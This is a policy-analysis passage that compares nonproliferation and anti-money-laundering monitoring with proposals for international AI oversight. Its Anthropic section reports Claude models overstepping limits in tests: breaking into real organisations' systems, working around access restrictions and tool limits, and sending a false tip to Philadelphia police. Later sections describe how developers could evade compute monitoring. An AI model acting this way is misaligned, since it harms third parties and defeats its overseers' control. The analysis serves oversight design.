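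In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubted that banks react this way. They reproduced Morse's estimate in a later, fuller version and then varied the data. In the results below, a coefficient of −0.157 means a fall of about 14 per cent.

| Model of bank liabilities | Observations | Effect of listing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, with economic controls | 656 | −0.157 | 0.045 |
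| Same observations, no controls | 656 | −0.148 | 0.046 |
| All countries with bank data, no controls | 2,680 | −0.029 | 0.019 |
| Missing controls filled in by estimation | 2,500 | +0.047 | 0.031 |

Morse's model could include only countries with complete economic data, which left ten of the 47 listed countries in the sample. Adding the others and 88 countries that the FATF never listed reduces the effect to under 3 per cent, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no significant fall in portfolio investment into listed countries. They point out that banks must consult many competing lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so they learn little from seeing a country on one more list.

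Their result weakens Morse's explanation more than her finding about laws. Governments may have legislated because they expected banks to punish them, whether or not banks did, which is how Case-Ruchala and Nance read the evidence. If they are right, public listing could become less effective as finance ministries learn that little happens to listed countries.

The finding about laws also has weaknesses. The FATF lists countries because their laws are poor, so listed countries have more laws left to pass. Listing also brings a reform plan and regular follow-up, so we cannot tell from Morse's comparison whether public shame or the follow-up led countries to pass laws. Still, unlike the 1540 Committee, the FATF gives a listed government a specific law to pass and a clear reason to pass it soon.

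It has again been easier to get governments to pass laws than to enforce them. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most still had trouble making them work. The FATF's lists may also have raised the 1540 Committee's figures. The Committee recorded a sharp rise between 2011 and 2016 in measures against financing illicit nuclear trade, and these were mainly laws of the kind the FATF was then pressing governments to pass.

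### Counter-terrorism: visits with confidential results

The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which monitors Resolution 1373, is the body most similar to the 1540 Committee. The same fifteen governments sit on both, but the Counter-Terrorism Committee's staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, travel far more. By June 2026 they had made more than 220 visits to more than 122 states, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Hungary makes the Counter-Terrorism Committee's assessment visit report public* (2026). The 1540 Committee's 2022 review lists visits to 16 states.

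The visits need the host's approval, and the results rarely become public. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments* says staff share their written survey of each state only with that state. The Committee stopped publishing national reports after 2006, and the Council ended the global surveys in 2021. The Counter-Terrorism Committee probably knows much more about enforcement than the 1540 Committee does, but keeps most of that knowledge private. Some hosts may agree to visits only because the findings stay private.

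Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what the visits achieve. In Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025), a former member of the staff writes that it remains unclear how much states read the assessments or act on them. Some reports appear long after the visit, if at all. In 2021 the Council asked the staff to review the impact of their visits, but by November 2025 nobody had published the review. But she credits the visits with prompting ministries to talk to one another, an effect Cupitt also saw in the reporting on Resolution 1540.

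Hungary is a useful exception. In July 2026 its government published the full report of a June 2025 visit, including its 72 recommendations. In a few years anyone will be able to check how many Hungary has followed.

### Why the comparisons can mislead

The biggest problem is that governments tend to accept intrusive monitoring where they already intend to behave well, a pattern Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw in voluntary treaties. Suppose that one of the 60 states that accept inspections cheats, compared with ten of the 40 that refuse. Cheating is then fifteen times as common among the states without inspections. But if the 60 joined because they had nothing to hide, inspections might have prevented no cheating at all. Comparing countries with and without the Additional Protocol could overstate its effect in the same way, since a country with a secret nuclear programme has the most reason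 to refuse it. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is less open to this objection, because its regional partners review many countries that had no part in writing the rules. But few of these countries are free to refuse, since they depend on banks in the countries that did write the rules. A body without that leverage could copy the FATF's lists and still not get its results.

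The regimes also monitor different things. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count shells, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspections may have worked better for chemical weapons partly because those weapons are easier to inspect. The difficulty of inspecting biological weapons is also one reason the biological convention has no inspectors, so a regime's design depends partly on what it monitors.

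Funding also matters. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on safeguards, whereas the 1540 Committee's direct budget was $3.1 million in 2011. Nobody knows how much the Committee could have achieved through reports and voluntary visits alone if it had had fifty experts.

Inspections make a regime look worse in one respect, because they uncover violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. The IAEA has found several states in breach of their agreements, while the 1540 Committee has never found a state in breach of the resolution. Comparing the two by their known violations would therefore wrongly favour the Committee.

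Comparing inspections in one country before and after the inspectors' powers change avoids some of these problems. Iraq's government and nuclear ambitions were much the same in early 1990 as in the summer of 1991. Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited agreed points and found nothing wrong. After the war, Iraq let them go almost anywhere, but only as a condition of the ceasefire, and they uncovered a weapons programme within months. The war changed other things too, and defectors and captured documents helped, but the case is strong evidence that inspectors find more when they have wider access.

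## Existing AI reporting and proposals for an international AI monitoring body

Current monitoring of AI is closer to the 1540 Committee's methods than to international inspection. Companies fill in questionnaires, governments sign declarations, and a few legislatures have begun to require reports of serious incidents. No international body has the right to send inspectors into an AI company or data centre. Researchers and politicians have proposed international bodies with stronger powers, several of them modelled on the regimes for nuclear material and money laundering.

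### What a monitor would watch

Developers create a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal values over weeks or months. They usually measure a run's size in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why so many proposals concentrate on compute. Large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations.

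A monitor would probably want information of four kinds.

| Subject | What a monitor would want to know | Who holds the information now |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | How large they are, and where and when they take place | Developers and data-centre operators |
| Model tests | Whether a model can help build weapons, break into computers or evade control | Developers and the testers they admit |
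| Incidents | What went wrong, who was affected and how soon anyone noticed | Developers, and sometimes the victims |
| National rules | What the law requires and whether officials enforce it | Governments |

The 1540 Committee mainly tracks the last of these. Private companies in very few countries hold most of the other information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent. Nearly every government could report on its own laws, but only a few could say much about the largest training runs.

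### What companies tell the OECD

In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, following talks known as the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. The companies that promised to take part at the start included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

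The questionnaire's seven parts cover how an organisation identifies risks, manages them and secures its systems, informs the public about its models, governs itself and handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research, and serves wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

Developers all answer the same questions, so their responses are easier to compare than national reports under Resolution 1540. But most of the questions concern procedures, so a company can truthfully write that it tests its models for dangerous abilities without disclosing the results. Companies can also decline to answer the questionnaire.

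### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms, according to CyberScoop's *UN seeks to build consensus on ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI*. Its task is to assess the risks and benefits of AI every year by reviewing existing research, so it depends on what companies and academics choose to publish.

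UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to GDN Online, governments met to discuss rules, and the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty. Pavlina Pavova, a cyber policy expert at a UN agency, told CyberScoop that the panel and the Dialogue are consultative, have no enforcement authority, and can at best build confidence.

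The International Scientific Panel on AI could still come to rely on national reports. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University describes an arrangement much like the one under Resolution 1540. Each government would assess its own AI risks and report to the UN, which would combine the reports and ask follow-up questions. She expects this to be cheaper for the UN and to make use of local knowledge, but warns that some reports would be late, incomplete or much less thorough than others. In her alternative, an observatory, such as those the OECD and UNESCO already run, would collect the same data on as many countries as possible. The 1540 Committee's experts did something similar when governments stopped sending new reports.

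### The Paris Call and the one-year deadline

In September 2026, leaders from about twenty countries and the European Commission jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign.

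The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports six countries and ten companies. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

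The declaration's commitments vary in strength. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to keeping a way to shut down models within their control. They promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could probably keep its present arrangements. On incidents, the signers only "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories, sharing information and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth.

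Two other commitments could matter more in practice. The signers agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models, and policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The West learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely through a scientist who defected, and employees may be just as important a check on what AI companies report.

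Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must answer for their systems as the makers of aircraft and medicines do (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

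Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. American support is uncertain. In September, President Trump brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Laws on reporting incidents

Some governments already impose reporting requirements on AI companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

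California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. From 2027, California's office is to publish only anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, much as the 1540 Committee publishes totals and avoids ranking states.

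These laws give officials a legal basis to punish failures to report, which the 1540 Committee lacks. But they depend on the company to notice an incident and describe it honestly. Compute reporting also depends on companies. Ansari found that the European Union's law, a 2023 American executive order that required large developers to report, and the United Kingdom's voluntary testing programme all relied on self-reported compute figures and provided no independent technical way to check them. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, though Ansari thinks it had already shown that governments can administer such reporting.

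### Anthropic's reports on its own models

In an unusually detailed self-report on 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

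Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. The search missed some records that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar or greater severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

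A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on outside websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world impact, and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

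One of the agencies, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police said the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, was unacceptable.

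The case supports self-reporting in one respect, because only Anthropic had the records that linked the tip to its model. If the company had kept quiet, the police would probably never have learned where the tip came from. An outside monitor without access to those records would not have found out either.

It also exposes several weaknesses. A company that was looking for incidents initially missed one and found it only because it was preparing records for outsiders. Readers cannot check the claim of minimal impact without knowing which organisations were involved. A legal deadline might not have helped the police much, because California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, not the day it happens. California's definition also focuses on incidents that cause or threaten serious harm, so a false tip that injured nobody would probably fall outside it.

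Anthropic's omissions are also mild, since the company corrected them in public, whereas Syria denied for years that it had a stockpile of chemical weapons. Anthropic's disclosures don't show how many incidents other developers have noticed but not reported, or missed because they never looked.

### Who would check whom

The main proposals for international oversight address this problem by giving someone other than the developer a role in checking, but they differ on where to place that checker.

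| Proposal | Who would report | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying national regulators | Companies to their regulator, governments to an international body | The regulator checks companies, and the international body checks the regulator |
| Inspection on the nuclear model | Governments or companies, in declarations | International inspectors |
| Monitoring chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud providers and, eventually, the chips | National or international auditors |
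| A new treaty | Governments that join | Inspectors, other members or both, depending on the draft |
| Extending Resolution 1540 | Governments, to the 1540 Committee | Nobody, unless the Security Council changed the mandate |

### Certifying national regulators

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists certification among the common proposals for an international AI body. Under the scheme that Robert Trager and other researchers set out in 2023, a new international organisation would write minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI. It would assess each country's regulator against those standards and certify the country, not individual companies. Member states would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries.

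The proposal is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' defences against money laundering, and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Companies would show their trade secrets only to their own regulator, which should make the proposal easier for governments to accept. It leaves out military AI because its proponents expect arms control to progress more slowly and hope civilian rules will prepare the way for it.

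Companies would still report on themselves, but a regulator would check their reports and an international auditor would check the regulator. This only works if the regulator verifies what companies send in. If it had no independent way to measure a training run, as Ansari found in all three jurisdictions, the auditor could certify a regulator that efficiently passes on unverified numbers.

The penalty's effect also depends on which country breaks the rules. Many governments could refuse AI products from a small country that declined to regulate, but few could refuse American products, because so much of their software comes from American companies. The plan would therefore probably have more influence on countries that want to sell into large markets than on the two countries where developers train most frontier models.

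### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Wasil and colleagues compared five international security arrangements to find lessons for AI: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that verification is essential. They argue that strong inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, and that the biological convention relied too heavily on self-reporting.

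An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would receive declarations of training runs and facilities and send its own inspectors to check them. Like the IAEA, it would probably have no power to punish violations. Wasil and colleagues also suggest giving the leading AI powers a special role in governing it, just as the IAEA reserves some board seats for countries with advanced nuclear programmes.

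The arms treaties offer a different model, in which two rivals inspect each other without an international agency. Under the first START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors kept a permanent presence at certain sites and could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. A similar agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI chips. But an arrangement between two countries can end when either of them loses interest. Russia stopped inspections under the latest US-Russian treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

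The need to protect confidential information would be a serious obstacle to international monitoring of AI. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it could expose companies' proprietary information. An AI developer has even more to lose from a careless inspector, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the model itself.

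Other supporters of the nuclear comparison stress what cooperating countries would gain. In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, presented nuclear institutions as a ready template. He proposed controlling where advanced chips go, licensing the data centres that developers use for training, and monitoring who trains very capable models. He told CyberScoop that countries that accepted the controls would get easier access to such models for peaceful work.

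Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also wants a body with a role like the nuclear agency's, but for nearly the opposite reason. He fears that restricting access would push people towards unsupervised models and deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers. He would let developers keep publishing model weights for anyone to download, and rely on security features in the chips to show what people run on them. He cites experiments in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents, a change too small for inspectors to detect if they monitored only the largest training runs.

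### Checking chips and data centres

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated each on a four-point scale from speculative to ready to use. The techniques an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

Regulators could already use cloud billing records to check what companies report. Suppose a company tells its regulator that it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, but its cloud provider's records show that it rented 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at 40 per cent they would have performed about 6 × 10²⁵, three times the declared amount. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or work for customers, but the regulator would have a specific discrepancy to ask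 about.

A company could avoid this check by using its own data centre or splitting the work among several providers. Ansari describes other methods that might help. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, and one classifier did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against a company that disguises its work. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

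Counters inside the chips would be harder to evade. Some proposals would place a small security processor beside the AI chip to record its operations, and others would adapt the counters that chips already have for finding faults. Ansari thinks the existing counters would be the weakest option against a determined cheat, because software can access them. No one has built a working prototype of a secure version. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would need another four years to spread widely. Even if manufacturers had begun in April 2026, when his paper appeared, the chips would not be in wide use until between late 2031 and 2034. A framework that met Guterres's deadline would therefore have to start with billing records, electricity data and human inspectors.

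Ansari also warns against waiting, because governments can most easily require such features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if the devices could be broken, and he sees the same standard in nuclear safeguards.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using similar tools to stop large training runs. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines limits built into chips, a global register of chip owners, and controls on chip production and exports. They compare the system to taxation, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold part of it in advance, and auditors later look for evasion. Without audits, they argue, people would secretly work around the rules. They acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is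 ready. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

### Draft treaties

Some proposals begin with legal commitments. Ansari summarises a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield for four linked institutions: national rules based on compute, an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership among American allies to develop frontier AI. Countries that signed the chip agreement would accept checks in return for access to chips, which would give them a reason to report honestly.

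*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is stricter, because its purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others obtain the bomb. The draft would also oblige governments to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous development anywhere. It argues that even one failure would be unacceptable. For the same reason, the treaty could hardly rely on governments' reports about themselves. The draft cites the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology early. This precedent is of limited help, because armies had little need for blinding lasers, while governments and companies expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

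The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian research institute CIGI, would have countries first agree on shared objectives and a way of making decisions, then add protocols on urgent subjects, including one on public safety and security. Starting with these easier commitments could bring in more governments quickly, but it would leave the difficult question of who may check whom to a later protocol that each government could decline to join.

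### Extending Resolution 1540 to AI

In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) proposes applying the existing resolution to AI. She argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver a weapon of mass destruction already counts as a "means of delivery", so the resolution's duties apply to it. She thinks the resolution leaves out general-purpose AI, because it seems to cover only things made for use with such weapons. She wants the Security Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of these weapons, and to issue guidelines for governments.

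The gap is probably narrower than she suggests, because the resolution's controls already cover dual-use goods on treaty or national lists. But states have no agreed list entry for AI models.

In theory, this would be the quickest route, since one resolution would bind every UN member. But Punzi does not discuss who would check the reports, and nobody would without a new mandate. The resolution would also not require anyone to report a large training run or a model that broke into a company's computers by mistake, and even the wider version would leave out most of what an AI monitor would watch.

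### The case against a new body

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy because uranium is scarce and has few uses, while AI has uses in almost every sector and people can copy many advanced models freely. It adds that AI is only one of many things that could help a country build terrible weapons, including physics degrees, which nobody proposes to control. The article describes it as uncertain whether models will teach unskilled people to make such weapons. The danger from hacking is already real, since Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

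The argument about copying is a strong objection to any attempt to control models after release, but a weaker one to monitoring the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A monitor could reasonably track those runs without trying to control released models, though it would then miss dangerous changes to models already in circulation.

A more serious problem is that the leading powers might not accept checks at all. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and says some problems in verifying advanced AI may have no technical solution. It therefore revives an idea from the early nuclear age, an international monopoly on development, which would need less intrusive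 monitoring but would require countries to give up some sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

Leading AI companies have moved closer to accepting outside checks, though not necessarily international ones. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three favoured independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about the government's role in it. Such a body could have access to most of the leading developers without a treaty, but China would be unlikely to trust its findings, and other governments would depend on what the United States chose to share.

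James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that the countries with the most AI may ignore advice from experts on the UN panel whose countries have little of it. He compared those experts to passengers telling the driver how to drive the bus. Tiffany Saade, who advises Lebanon's government on AI, replied that including those countries is the point, because AI will soon affect their people too. She also thinks leading governments and developers will need real incentives to follow the UN's recommendations.

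## Which lessons from 1540 apply to an AI monitoring body

Many of the AI proposals include national reports, questionnaires and offers of help, which closely resemble the 1540 Committee's tools. How well the Committee's experience applies to AI depends on who would write the reports and what they would gain by leaving something out.

### How far the comparison holds

Resolution 1540 requires 193 governments to guard against smugglers and terrorists, whom almost all of them fear. A health ministry that locks up its anthrax samples makes its own country safer and gives up no advantage to a rival. Some governments had reasons to go slowly. Malaysia worried about its ports, and Syria had a stockpile to hide. But most thin reports probably came from governments that lacked staff or interest.

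An AI monitoring body would depend on a few companies and their host governments for information, mostly about their own conduct. A developer that declares a large training run tells competitors roughly what it is building, and one that reports a serious incident invites lawsuits and closer regulation. Host governments may have military projects to protect, or may want their national industry to stay ahead.

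Baker (2023) adds, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that if states can see that monitoring is weak, each has more reason to break an agreement early, before a rival does. The argument assumes something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Washington and Beijing may well see competition over AI that way. Biosecurity is different, because one government's lax laboratory security gives another no reason to relax its own.

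AI also changes much faster than the Committee can. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The Committee reviews states' progress roughly every five years, and at that growth rate quarterly sales of computing power would grow almost a hundredfold between reviews.

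The 1540 Committee's methods are much better suited to preventing misuse of AI than to monitoring the companies that build frontier models. A person who uses a released model to design a pathogen is a non-state actor, and nearly every government wants to stop that person. Preventing misuse requires laws in many countries, and officials in poorer countries need training to apply them. Reports and offers of help could support these laws roughly as they did under Resolution 1540, with the same weakness in enforcement.

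### When hiding pays

A simple inspection model helps show when a self-report is likely to be honest. Suppose a developer would gain G by hiding a training run or an incident, has a probability p of being caught, and would pay a penalty F if caught. Hiding is profitable on average when G is greater than p × F. For example, if the developer would gain $100 million and the penalty is $300 million, hiding is profitable when the chance of detection is below one in three.

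| Arrangement | Chance of paying the penalty | Average cost of hiding | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports only | 2% | $6 million | Yes |
| Self-reports compared with billing records | 20% | $60 million | Yes |
| Billing records and inspectors | 50% | $150 million | No |
| The same, but members act on one finding in four | 12.5% | $37.5 million | Yes |

With these figures, hiding is unprofitable once the chance of a penalty exceeds one in three. If detection also eliminated the $100 million gain, that threshold would fall to one in four. The model also shows why good inspectors deter few people if members seldom act on what they find. The IAEA faced this problem in 2026, when its findings on Iran went to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed action.

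Under Resolution 1540, the chance of being caught (p) is close to zero and there is no set penalty, yet most governments have passed at least some of the required laws. This fits the model only if the gain from not complying (G) was small or negative, because governments lost little by passing these laws or wanted many of them anyway. The Committee's record is therefore weak evidence about how a party with much to gain from secrecy would behave. Syria, which was such a party, reported five times without admitting to its weapons.

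Present AI laws add little deterrence. California caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the penalty would deter a company only from omissions that would gain it less than that, unless lawsuits or lost customers added to the cost.

Some managers would report honestly even at a loss, and one employee who objects can sharply raise the chance of detection. The model leaves out both, among other things. G, the gain from hiding, includes more than the profits of cheating. If reporting meant showing inspectors an AI model's weights, a developer with nothing to hide would still have reason to refuse. Baker therefore gives high priority to developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. Such methods would reduce G, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter hiding.

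### What a high reporting rate can miss

The 1540 Committee has received first reports from 185 of 193 states (95.9 per cent). An AI monitoring body could receive reports from 192 of them (99.5 per cent) and still miss a fifth of the activity if the one state that refused had 20 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The real shares are more lopsided than that. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

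| Who refuses to report | States that report | AI compute covered |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical state with 20% of compute | 192 of 193 (99.5%) | 80% |
| China | 192 of 193 (99.5%) | about 90% |
| United States | 192 of 193 (99.5%) | about 28% |
| United States and China | 191 of 193 (99.0%) | about 18% |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 2 of 193 (1.0%) | about 82% |

In a count of reports, a small island state's refusal to report matters as much as a refusal by the United States. An AI body should therefore publish the share of the world's compute covered by checked figures, and treat the number of reporting states as a minor detail.

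The figures above count chips by location. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many owners rent out their chips through cloud services and some are based in another country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. A Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia from an American company could appear in three governments' reports or in none. Much of the compute also goes to work other than frontier development, and Epoch AI found that the top frontier developers do not use a large part of it, so 82 per cent of compute may correspond to a higher or lower share of frontier training.

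Some governments may also not know what they have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total compute. If the Chinese government reported only chips that companies had bought legally or made domestically, its report could look complete but omit that third.

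The concentration of AI compute also makes monitoring easier in one respect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large data centres, operating or under construction, account for roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the top 60 are in China. Inspectors could visit sixty sites in a year, whereas nobody could inspect every port and laboratory that Resolution 1540 covers. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections.

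### Binding duties and a common form

The Security Council only called on states to report, and many governments stopped after one or two reports. Governments could also stop reporting under an AI agreement that only requests reports. Outdated information would do more harm there than under 1540, since a two-year-old figure for a country's AI compute is nearly useless.

Duties need to be precise as well as binding. Resolution 1540 requires states to secure dangerous materials, but many have few such measures on record, partly because the Security Council left the duty so vague. An AI monitoring body would do better to require its members to report a few specific things, such as the location and size of every large chip cluster, every training run above a threshold, and every serious incident within a fixed number of days.

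A serious objection to a binding duty is that the leading powers can refuse it. The United States and China signed neither the leaders' call in September nor the Paris Call, although both are much less demanding. A body that insisted on binding duties might therefore begin with the members that matter least. For countries with little compute, a request with an annual deadline would probably be enough, since the Biological Weapons Convention gets more than a hundred reports a year that way. But a request would let the two leading countries stop reporting just when they had something to hide.

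The form of the reports matters as well. In the 1540 Committee's matrix, Syria's denial earned an X like a real law. An AI body should collect quantities and dates:

- for a data centre, the number and type of chips, who owns them and who uses them;
- for a training run, the number of operations, the start and end dates, and how the developer measured them;
- for an incident, the day it happened, the day the developer noticed it, and the day the developer told the authorities;
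- for a national rule, the year of adoption, and the number of inspections and penalties since.

With three dates for each incident, officials could have seen at once that Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, and how many of those days passed before anyone noticed it.

Standard forms create problems of their own. Companies learn to tailor their answers to the form, and a developer that must report every training run above a threshold can split one run into several smaller ones. Governments may also come to treat completing the form as the goal. Addressing these problems requires someone who can check the entries. A body that changes its form can also lose the ability to compare years, as the Committee partly did in 2017. Using the old and new forms together for one year would solve this with little extra work.

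### Evidence from outside the reporting government

Almost all the sources that the Committee's experts consult come from the reporting governments, so these sources can fill gaps but rarely expose a false statement.

Several parties hold records of AI chips, and a monitoring body can compare them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap of about $3 billion arose while Malaysia had a Strategic Trade Act that would have qualified it for an X in the matrix. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices can differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country, but it gives a monitor a specific amount and trade route to ask about.

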